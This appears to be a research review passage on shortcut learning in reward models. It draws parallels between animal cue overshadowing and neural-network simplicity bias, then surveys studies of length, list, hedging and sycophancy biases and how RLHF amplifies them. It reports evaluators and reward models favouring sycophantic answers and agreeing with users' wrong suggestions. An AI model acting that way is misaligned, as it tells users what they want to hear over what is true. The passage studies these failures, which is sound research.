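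If developers instead asked judges which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better, an attractive format could sway the judges most easily, because the decision is so close. Random labels avoid that problem because the judge only has to decide whether the answers are about equal. Moya and colleagues tested ties only in controlled settings and say that constructing them systematically at scale is still an open problem.

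### Choosing the most useful ties

Some ties teach a model much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study how to choose a small number from a larger pool. If the model already gives both responses the same score, a tie has no effect. Otherwise, its average push is proportional to

tanh(m/2) × δ

where m is the difference between the two scores. For the same δ, a score difference of 2 produces a push about 7.6 times as strong as a difference of 0.2.

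A strong push on one weight does not always help, because training can readjust the others in response. The researchers therefore derived an influence score that predicts how much each tie will reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. In linear models, the score correctly predicted whether a single tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. But calculating it requires detailed information about how the training loss changes with the weights, which takes a lot of computation to obtain for a large model.

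A simpler method picks the ties with the largest score differences. The researchers prove that this works best on average among methods that use only those differences, if the irrelevant differences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution and the ties have only a small effect on training. In linear models, 100 ties chosen this way worked about as well as 300 chosen at random.

The simple method also worked in language models. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the preferred answer was always the safer of two. The safer answer usually had more emojis during training and fewer in the test. On this task, 500 selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for random ties. The advantage narrowed as the researchers used more of the pool, since both methods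 eventually selected the same ties.

The new hotel task also gave each hotel's quality a fixed random component. The irrelevant attributes correlated with overall quality, so they could provide information about this component that price, distance and rating could not. Ties therefore discouraged the model from using information that helped in training but misled it once the researchers reversed the correlation.

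## Cue salience in animals and simplicity bias in neural networks

When two cues always occur together, the data cannot show which one is responsible for an outcome, so how much is learned about each depends on the learner. Animals tend to learn more about the cue that stands out, and neural networks tend to rely on the feature that is easiest to extract. In simple models, the same math describes both tendencies.

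### Overshadowing

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, described dogs that were trained with two cues together but later responded to only one of them, an effect psychologists call overshadowing. For example, after a dog was trained with a touch on the skin and a cold stimulus together, it salivated to the touch alone but not to the cold alone.

Experiments with pairs of sounds suggested that the relative strength of the cues mattered. When a whistle and a tone seemed equally loud to a human listener, each sound later produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute when played alone. When the same whistle accompanied a weaker tone, the whistle produced seven drops in 30 seconds and the tone produced one.

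A weak tone might produce little saliva even when trained alone. Pavlov gives no figure for this, though he does say that overshadowed cues easily gained strong effects when trained separately. Kamin pointed out that some of the dogs had already been conditioned to the stronger cue, so part of the overshadowing may have been blocking. His own rats had no such history, and after training with a noise and a light together, every one showed some fear of each cue.

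*Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* reports an experiment with people that included the missing comparison. Participants learned to predict outcomes from a colour and a symbol shown together, and the researchers compared their ratings of each with ratings of control cues. People can take in a colour at a glance, but a symbol needs more time and effort. When each pair appeared for one second, the colour overshadowed the symbol, but not vice versa. When each pair appeared for nine seconds, participants rated the two about equally but still lower than the control cues, which means that each had overshadowed the other.

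The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains overshadowing by having the cues share one prediction error. The more salient cue gains value faster and leaves less error for the other. But on the first trial neither cue has any value yet, so the rule predicts no overshadowing. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, cite evidence that overshadowing can occur after a single pairing. They note that this might be a different effect, in which an animal responds less to one cue because on its own it doesn't resemble the combination used in training.

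Another difficulty for the Rescorla–Wagner rule is that an overshadowed cue can recover. Matzel, Shuster and Miller (1987), in *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound*, gave rats a shock at the end of a tone, with a light on during the second half of the tone. The tone overshadowed the light, but the rats became more afraid of the light after the researchers extinguished fear of the tone. Under the rule, presenting the tone alone cannot change the light's value. The rats may have learned about the light during training, with the tone suppressing their response to it.

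### Salience and learned attention

Salience is how strongly a cue stands out, for example because it is loud or bright. It corresponds to α in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, where α stays fixed during training. Associability is how readily an animal learns about a cue, and it can change with experience. Sosa and Treviño treat associability as the sum of unacquired salience and acquired salience. Unacquired salience comes from the cue's physical properties, and acquired salience comes from the animal's experience with the cue.

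Theories differ on what changes a cue's associability. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals attend more to the cues that best predict an outcome, whereas John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that they attend more to cues that have recently led to a surprise. If food has followed a light a hundred times, Mackintosh's theory implies high attention to the light, while the Pearce–Hall theory implies low attention because the food is no longer surprising.

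Sosa and Treviño describe experiments in which untrained rats reared up towards a light or touched the bulb when it came on. They did this less after seeing the light repeatedly without consequence, and more after it was paired with food. So a cue's loudness or brightness does not fully determine how much attention it gets. But both theories can explain the increase, because the food is surprising at first and the light soon comes to predict it.

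The experiment with colours and symbols shows that learned attention can protect a cue from overshadowing. After people learned that colour mattered for predicting an outcome, a symbol no longer overshadowed a new colour. Training that made symbols relevant protected symbols in the same way.

More recent theories combine predictiveness and surprise. In one, by Guillem Esber and Mark Haselgrove, a cue gains salience from every significant outcome it predicts, including the absence of something expected. In simulations of this theory, a faint cue has an S-shaped learning curve because it gains value slowly until that value attracts more attention to it. Sosa and Treviño note that researchers still need to test whether faint cues regularly produce such curves in animals.

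### Simplicity bias

In 1904, a horse called Clever Hans drew worldwide attention for seeming to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. It was responding to small movements its trainer made without realising. These movements were a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in familiar conditions but fails when conditions change. Shortcut learning means relying on such a feature instead of the one that defines the task.

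A neural network may learn a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. But networks can also prefer a feature that is only as predictive as another, or even less predictive. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on features that are easy to extract. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that researchers lacked a general definition of a feature, so they often studied the bias in artificial datasets where they could choose the features themselves.

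Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which simple and complex features predicted the class equally well. Each example had 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated them. Each of the other 49 numbers also identified the class perfectly, but its values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cuts. The researchers defined a feature as simpler if it needed fewer cuts.

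After training, the researchers shuffled the simple feature among the examples, and the networks' ability to tell the classes apart fell to chance. When they shuffled all 49 complex features instead, the networks' performance remained perfect and their confidence barely changed. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature, which shows that they were able to learn the complex ones. An overshadowing experiment needs the same control, in which the animal learns about the weaker cue alone.

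The pattern also appeared with images. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another test, the simple feature was only 95% predictive, while the complex ones were 100% predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached a test accuracy of about 95%. They fitted more than 98% of their training examples, so they must have learned many of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. Averaging several networks did not remove the bias.

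Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network with one simple and one complex feature. The weights on the complex feature hardly moved from their random starting values. By contrast, Matzel and colleagues' rats may have learned about the overshadowed light without showing it.

### Gradient starvation

Like other networks trained with cross-entropy loss, a reward model learns little from examples it already gets right with confidence. If length alone puts the preferred answer 4 points ahead, that pair's training signal about accuracy is only about 1/28 as strong as it was before training.

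*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which features that appear in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones. In preference data, the two answers may differ in length in almost every pair, while a particular factual error may appear in only a few pairs. The length differences would then slow a reward model's learning of the error.

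*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only horizontal position, leaving the boundary very close to some of the points. Training for longer or using a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

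They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, strengthening the stronger of two linked features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights restored the curved boundary in their example. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident in one feature that almost no error remains to drive learning about the others.

Gradient starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature stays reliable, because ignoring weaker features may prevent a network from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

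### The same split in animals and machines

Suppose a loud tone and a dim light always come on together before food. The tone has a salience of 0.4 and the light 0.1, the food supports a value of 1, and β is 1. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the two cues gain value as follows.

| Trial | Error before learning | Tone | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
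| After many trials | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Now suppose a linear model must predict a signal s from two copies of it, one twice as large as the other. Its prediction is

w₁ × 2s + w₂ × s

and both weights start at 0. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by its input. With s = 1 and a step size of 0.1, w₁ changes by 0.2 times the error and w₂ by 0.1 times the error. Because the model multiplies w₁ by 2, the larger copy's contribution to the prediction changes by 0.4 times the error. The two contributions therefore follow the table exactly and end at 0.8 and 0.2. Making a copy twice as large gives it four times as much credit.

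The 4 to 1 split also holds for a reward model with a linear score, because the logistic error scales both contributions by the same factor. Suppose the better answer is always correct and numbered, and the model represents numbering twice as strongly as correctness. If training makes these answers score 2 points higher than the worse ones, 1.6 of those points come from numbering and 0.4 from correctness. If the model then compares a correct, unnumbered answer with a wrong, numbered one, it gives the correct answer a 23% chance of being preferred.

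These results depend on the starting values. If the tone and light had each started at 1 after separate training, together they would predict too much food, and their values would fall to 0.2 for the tone and 0.8 for the light. The tone would lose more because it is more salient. In one experiment, Pavlov found no overshadowing when he had first conditioned the two cues separately. He concluded that the later training left the earlier connections intact, which the rule does not predict.

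Salience matters less when experience separates the cues. Suppose the dim light signals food, and rewarded trials with both cues alternate with unrewarded trials of the tone alone. The only stable values are then 1 for the light and 0 for the tone. After ten rounds of the two trial types, the light's value is 0.49, but it would be 0.89 if the saliences were swapped. After 50 rounds, the light's value is 0.95 with the original saliences and almost 1 with them swapped. In these linear models, salience mainly affects how fast each cue gains value, as long as the data distinguish the cues and training continues long enough.

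Extra layers can make an uneven split more extreme. Suppose each copy of the signal passes through two adjustable weights in a row, all starting at 0.1. A copy that contributes more then learns faster. With very small steps, the larger copy ends with 93% of the credit instead of 80%, or 99% if the weights start at 0.01. This resembles theories of learned attention, in which a cue that has gained value becomes easier to learn about, but the network's effect comes from multiplying weights together and doesn't require a separate attention mechanism.

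### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two reasons a network might use a feature: its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that was 90% predictive and a shortcut that was no more predictive, then amplified the shortcut to make it more available.

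The two features were partly correlated, so even an ideal classifier would give the shortcut some weight. The researchers therefore compared each network with the ideal classifier for the same data. When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

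Linear models were relatively unbiased. This is consistent with the 80–20 split in the worked example, where the two inputs were exact copies. Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes pointed to different labels, so a model could learn from the data how predictive each one was. Even with that information, nonlinear networks did not fully correct the bias.

In their theory for networks with one hidden layer, a network with standard ReLU units relies more on the feature with the larger value of *a* × μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance from each class average to the midpoint between the two averages. A feature that is 90% predictive has μ = 1.28, and one that is 85% predictive has μ = 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the weaker predictor if that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The theory uses several approximations,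 so this threshold is only a rough guide.

The researchers also changed availability in images. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square each indicated the class, and an image network relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In another, networks classified birds as landbirds or waterbirds in images where the background usually matched the type of bird. On images where the background didn't match, accuracy improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took away the background's colour. These changes provide stronger evidence that availability matters than the observation that networks use backgrounds.

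Availability is difficult to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability was higher for shortcuts that correlated more strongly with the correct label, so a high value may partly reflect predictivity. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns after another.

### Simplicity bias in reward models

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats several known problems in reward models as shortcut learning, including preferences for long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy. In its experiments, reward models trained to ignore such features were more accurate on unfamiliar tasks. This suggests that models without this training had relied on shortcuts, but not that availability was the reason. The shortcuts may have predicted the labels well, or the annotators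 may have liked them.

The hotel experiment by Moya and colleagues comes closer to testing simplicity bias, because the language model had to combine several facts to identify the better hotel, while the irrelevant attributes were probably easier to use. But the researchers did not vary how hard it was to work out a hotel's quality, so the experiment does not measure the effect of availability.

Researchers could measure it by holding predictivity constant and changing only the difficulty of the task. For example, correctness and length could each agree with the label in 90% of preference pairs. The wrong answers would contain obvious arithmetic mistakes in one version and subtle errors in a long proof in the other. If reward models gave length more weight in the second version, even when annotators had judged both kinds of error perfectly, availability would be a likely cause.

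In preference data, availability should also depend on how the two answers differ. A polite tone shared by both answers cancels out of the comparison, however easy it is to detect. But if one answer is 300 words longer and the only factual difference is a date, the length difference may be much easier for a model to use than the date. Moya and colleagues say that theories of simplicity bias in ordinary classification do not extend to preference training. But in their own linear analysis, preference training is logistic regression on feature differences, so the basic mechanism of gradient starvation can still operate.

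### What makes a cue easy to learn about

Which cue dominates in animals depends partly on the species and the outcome. According to *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task*, quail that became ill after drinking coloured, flavoured water learned about the colour at the expense of the flavour, while rats did the reverse. In pigeons, a visual cue dominated a sound when the birds worked for food, but the sound dominated when they had to avoid something unpleasant. A single salience number for each cue, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, cannot represent this dependence on the outcome, but a separate number for each combination of cue and outcome could.

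The zebrafish learned about a visual signal that came with a magnetic field, and the signal completely overshadowed the field. Yet the fish responded less when the stronger of two fields accompanied the visual signal than when the signal appeared alone. A cue can therefore influence an animal's behaviour without the animal learning to use it as a signal.

Which cues a neural network can easily extract depends on its architecture, earlier training and the form of its input. An image network receives pixels, so a large background can have more influence than a small bird. A language model receives text divided into short pieces, so a list marker appears directly in the input, while recognising a false claim may require knowledge and several steps of reasoning. A person might notice the false claim immediately and barely register the list marker.

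Pretraining may be the closest counterpart to an animal's evolutionary history, because it shapes which features are easy to use before the reward model sees any preference data. But pretraining prepares the model less directly for its later task than evolution prepares the animal. Rats probably learn readily about flavours because noticing bad food helped their ancestors survive. A language model first learns features that help it predict text, which may not be the ones that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

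## Length, formatting and tone in language-model reward models

Reward models often score long answers higher than short ones, but the difference in average scores also includes the effects of other features that vary with length. Like ΔP, this difference is misleading when another cue explains the outcome.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) imagine a collection of texts in which the most negative ones also have more typos. A reward model that penalises typos will then seem to penalise negative opinions, even if opinions don't affect its scores.

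Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, and language models can write them cheaply. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. However, language models also tend to make unrequested changes.

### Rewriting an answer twice

RATE compares two rewrites of an answer with each other, not with the original. If an answer lacks a feature, a language model adds it and then rewrites the result to remove it. Both versions have been rewritten, so unintended improvements should raise both scores equally and cancel out.

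The researchers tested the method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews and the reward model FsfairX score them. One review gave these results:

| Version | First letter | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Consonant | None | −5.6 |
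| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | None | −5.6 |

In the first two rows, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing the last two rows gives the right answer, 0. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites became increasingly wrong.

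The proof that RATE works assumes that unintended changes are equally likely whether the language model is adding the feature or removing it, and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature. If a language model adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and drops them whenever it shortens one, RATE will count the effect of the headings as an effect of length.

Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length in several leading reward models of the time than raw comparisons did. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the raw comparisons. That conclusion does not hold for reward models in general, because later tests found clear effects of length, some favouring longer responses and others favouring shorter ones.

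### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to study five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature they made 100 pairs of answers, one with the feature amplified and one without. They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs, and three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair.

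Skew is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the amplified answer. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of the three people. An ideal model would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people, which need not be 50%.

A reward model can match people's skew and still disagree with the human majority about every pair, if each chooses the more flattering answer in half the pairs but never in the same ones. The reward models' skew for sycophancy was close to people's, but their miscalibration was about 41%.

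Skew also doesn't measure the size of a preference, since even a tiny lead in score counts as a win. RATE's original measure, the average change in score, would show how large the effect was.

### What models and people preferred

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness.

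The human judgements were noisy, particularly for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The rate for length was 71.9%, so the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs with a majority. If they had picked at random among the two answers and a tie, they would have been unanimous on about 14% of such pairs. Some of the models' apparent errors on length may therefore come from unreliable votes on individual pairs.

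People agreed most about vagueness, but three of the researchers made those judgments because the questions required technical knowledge. The rewriting may also have changed more than vagueness. In the paper's example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one uses a series of labelled headings. If this was common, a preference for structure could have made the models' preference for vagueness look stronger than it was.

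The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Across the altered pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, however, structure and jargon both correlated positively with the annotators' choices, so the difference does not show that the models learned the opposite of what their training labels taught. The people who judged the altered pairs also did not label the training data, and rewriting made each feature more conspicuous than usual.

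### Lists as a hard case

When only one answer in a training pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In the altered pairs, the reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not establish that training exaggerated the annotators' preference.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that leads by 0.64 points has a 65.5% chance of being preferred. A reward model that had learned exactly this bonus for structure would reproduce the annotators' preference accurately, but it would score the structured answer higher in every otherwise equal pair, giving it a skew of 100%.

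People preferred the structured answers in the altered pairs about as often as the models did, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five features. If the goal is to predict what people choose, the models' preference for structure needed little correction.

The preference is more clearly an error when it outweighs correctness. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has an easy part, where the better answer is also more stylish, and a hard part, where it is plainer. Shinoda and colleagues report the following accuracies for three reward models. The largest, INF-ORM, ranked first on another benchmark in late 2025.

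| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Better answer more stylish | Better answer plainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 2 billion | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 7 billion | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 92.8% | 52.4% |

All three models did about as well as guessing when style favoured the worse answer. The largest model was more accurate on both parts, but the gap between the two parts hardly changed.

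### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and added 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon.

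Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The results varied considerably between features.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
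| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer answer less often but did not clearly choose the right answer more often. The models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so pushing them away from these features risked making the models worse.

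This is a predictable risk of a design that teaches a model to penalise the feature. The ties that Moya and colleagues proposed would instead teach it to ignore the feature. The test pairs also came from GPT-4o with similar rewriting instructions, so the retrained models may have learned to recognise how GPT-4o adds jargon or vagueness, and might do less well on answers from other writers.

### Length bias in both directions

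In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length could override correctness in five reward models. The oldest, DeBERTa, dates from 2023, and the other four are recent models near the top of a public ranking. For each school mathematics problem in a set, the researchers collected a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words on average. A language model then expanded the correct answer to about 480 words.

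A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. The last column of the table shows accuracy for long correct answers after the researchers corrected the models' internal states.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
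| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when they were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The newer models instead scored 7 to 25 points lower when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

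Some of the drop could be due to errors in the expanded answers. The model that expanded them was fairly small, and its additions may have introduced mistakes or confusing explanations even when the final answer stayed correct. The newer models also do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broader collection of questions, all five still tended to give longer answers higher scores (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.61). These correlations do not control for quality, so the longer answers may simply have been better.

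The two results are compatible if the newer models reward the content that usually makes an answer long but penalize padding. A reader might want this, provided a padded correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one.

### Hedging, answer order and familiar styles

Reward models can also score a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is hedged. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated directly. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

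A preference for directness makes sense when a model can identify the right answer, but it should weaken when the model is wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference hardly weakened on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where it preferred the direct version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time on questions it got right and 98.6% on questions it got wrong.

The researchers also added a label of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers. They measured whether a reward model gave higher scores to more confident answers on the questions it could answer correctly. The best correlation was 0.35, and DeBERTa's was close to zero. Training a system on these scores would do little to make it sound unsure when it was likely to be wrong.

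A reward model scores each response separately, but its accuracy can depend on the order in which a question lists the answer options. Fein and colleagues varied the position of the correct option and found that every model's accuracy changed on at least some tests. When the options for mathematics questions were listed in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On another set of tasks, the same model showed no difference. DeBERTa generally favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

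The same study tested whether reward models score the writing styles of particular language models higher. The researchers took 4,800 responses and measured how probable each one was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. The correlations between this measure and the reward models' scores were weak on average, around 0.1 in size, but some were larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37.

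These correlations do not separate style from quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may write better answers than some of the other models compared, in which case a reward model should favour text that resembles Qwen's. Rewriting the same content in the styles of different models would be a stronger test, though keeping the quality constant would be hard.

### Sycophancy as tone and as agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues treated sycophancy mainly as a matter of tone. They used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and varied how agreeable the answers were. Such questions have no single correct answer, and people chose the more agreeable version about half the time. People may welcome some warmth, so preferring it is not necessarily an error.

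Agreeing with a false claim is a clearer failure. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added an answer suggested by the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the models gave the higher score to a response that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
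|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B behaved like a typical sycophantic evaluator, almost always accepting correct suggestions and often accepting wrong ones. DeBERTa accepted correct and wrong suggestions about equally often. It had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, but chose a wrong answer about 40% of the time when the user suggested the right one. The extra text itself seems to have caused some of its errors.

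### Removing a direction from the model's internal state

The correction in the length table, which Fein and colleagues call mechanistic reward shaping, requires no retraining. The researchers took a reward model's internal state at the end of each response, a long list of numbers called h, and averaged it over verbose answers and over concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

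h′ = h − (p·h)p

If the last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum w·h, subtracting the verbosity component (p·h)p from h lowers the score by (p·h)(w·p). The first factor measures how verbose the response is along the direction p, and the second measures how strongly the reward model rewards verbosity. If the model penalizes verbosity, w·p is negative and the same subtraction raises the scores of long answers. The method can therefore correct a bias either for or against verbosity.

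Removing a direction for length narrowed the length gap in all five models, although DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about chance. Removing a direction for hedging also worked well, leaving an average hedging penalty between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Removing directions for answer order helped some models but not others. With all three corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

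The method did not work well on sycophancy or model-specific style. For sycophancy, the researchers computed a direction for agreeing with the user, but removing it also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right. On MMLU, removing the direction reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. On questions the model had got wrong by itself, correct suggestions then led it to the right answer 37% of the time, down from 83%.

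A further test suggests why. In the four newer models, a simple classifier could use h to separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly. Removing one direction took away most of that ability, so the information about length lay largely along that direction. Even before any direction was removed, the same kind of classifier struggled to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. If the model represents both kinds of agreement in nearly the same way, subtracting a direction cannot remove only the harmful kind.

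### Annotators, AI judges and base models

The people who label the data favored structured answers, which suggests that some of these preferences come from them. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, a much weaker preference than the one for structure. The models' preference for jargon may therefore have another source.

AI-written labels could be one source of bias in reward models. If a language model favours sycophantic answers 75 to 85% of the time, any reward model trained on its choices would learn the same preference. Fein and colleagues similarly suggest that reward models may pick up the styles of the language models that wrote or labelled their training data. The evidence for both effects is indirect. A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and compare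 their scores on counterfactual pairs.

Reward models also inherit preferences from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. The one based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

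The pattern extended to broader groups of words. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and the Llama-based models still scored words about relationships highly. The language models they were built on showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

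To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With other datasets, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

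Ordinary preference pairs rarely contrast love with freedom, so training may leave much of a reward model's starting preference between them in place. As with cues that always occur together, starting values may matter because the data do not show which of the two to favor.

The question about the greatest thing has no correct answer, so these results show an inherited preference that may not be an error. They also don't show that a preference for length or lists comes from the same source. The training method may also affect how long inherited preferences last. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between two other reward models after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The developers of those models used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the base model's preferences.

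## What happens when a model is trained against a biased evaluator

A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to answers with lists can produce a chatbot that uses lists in almost every answer, even if the bias never grows. Selection and training favour the easiest way to raise the score, and adding a list is usually easier for a language model than improving an answer.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

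Suppose a policy's answers are equally likely to be weak, fair or good, and a reward model gives them 0, 1 or 2 points. One in five answers at each level contains a list, which adds 0.1 points. This bonus is too small to lift a fair answer above a good one. Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, has the following effect.

| Answers per prompt | Selected answers that are good | Selected answers with a list |
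|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 32% |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Choosing from four answers instead of one mainly improves quality. With 16, nearly every selected answer is good, so the main difference left to select on is whether an answer has a list. A list bonus of 0.001 would give the same percentages, because it only has to break ties.

Real answers have more than three levels of quality. If quality varies smoothly, increasing n keeps producing slightly better answers, and such a small bonus has much less effect. The bias therefore matters most when the policy cannot produce better answers or the reward model does not score them higher.

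Training can enlarge a bias in a similar way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained policy's probability of giving a response is proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(k × score)

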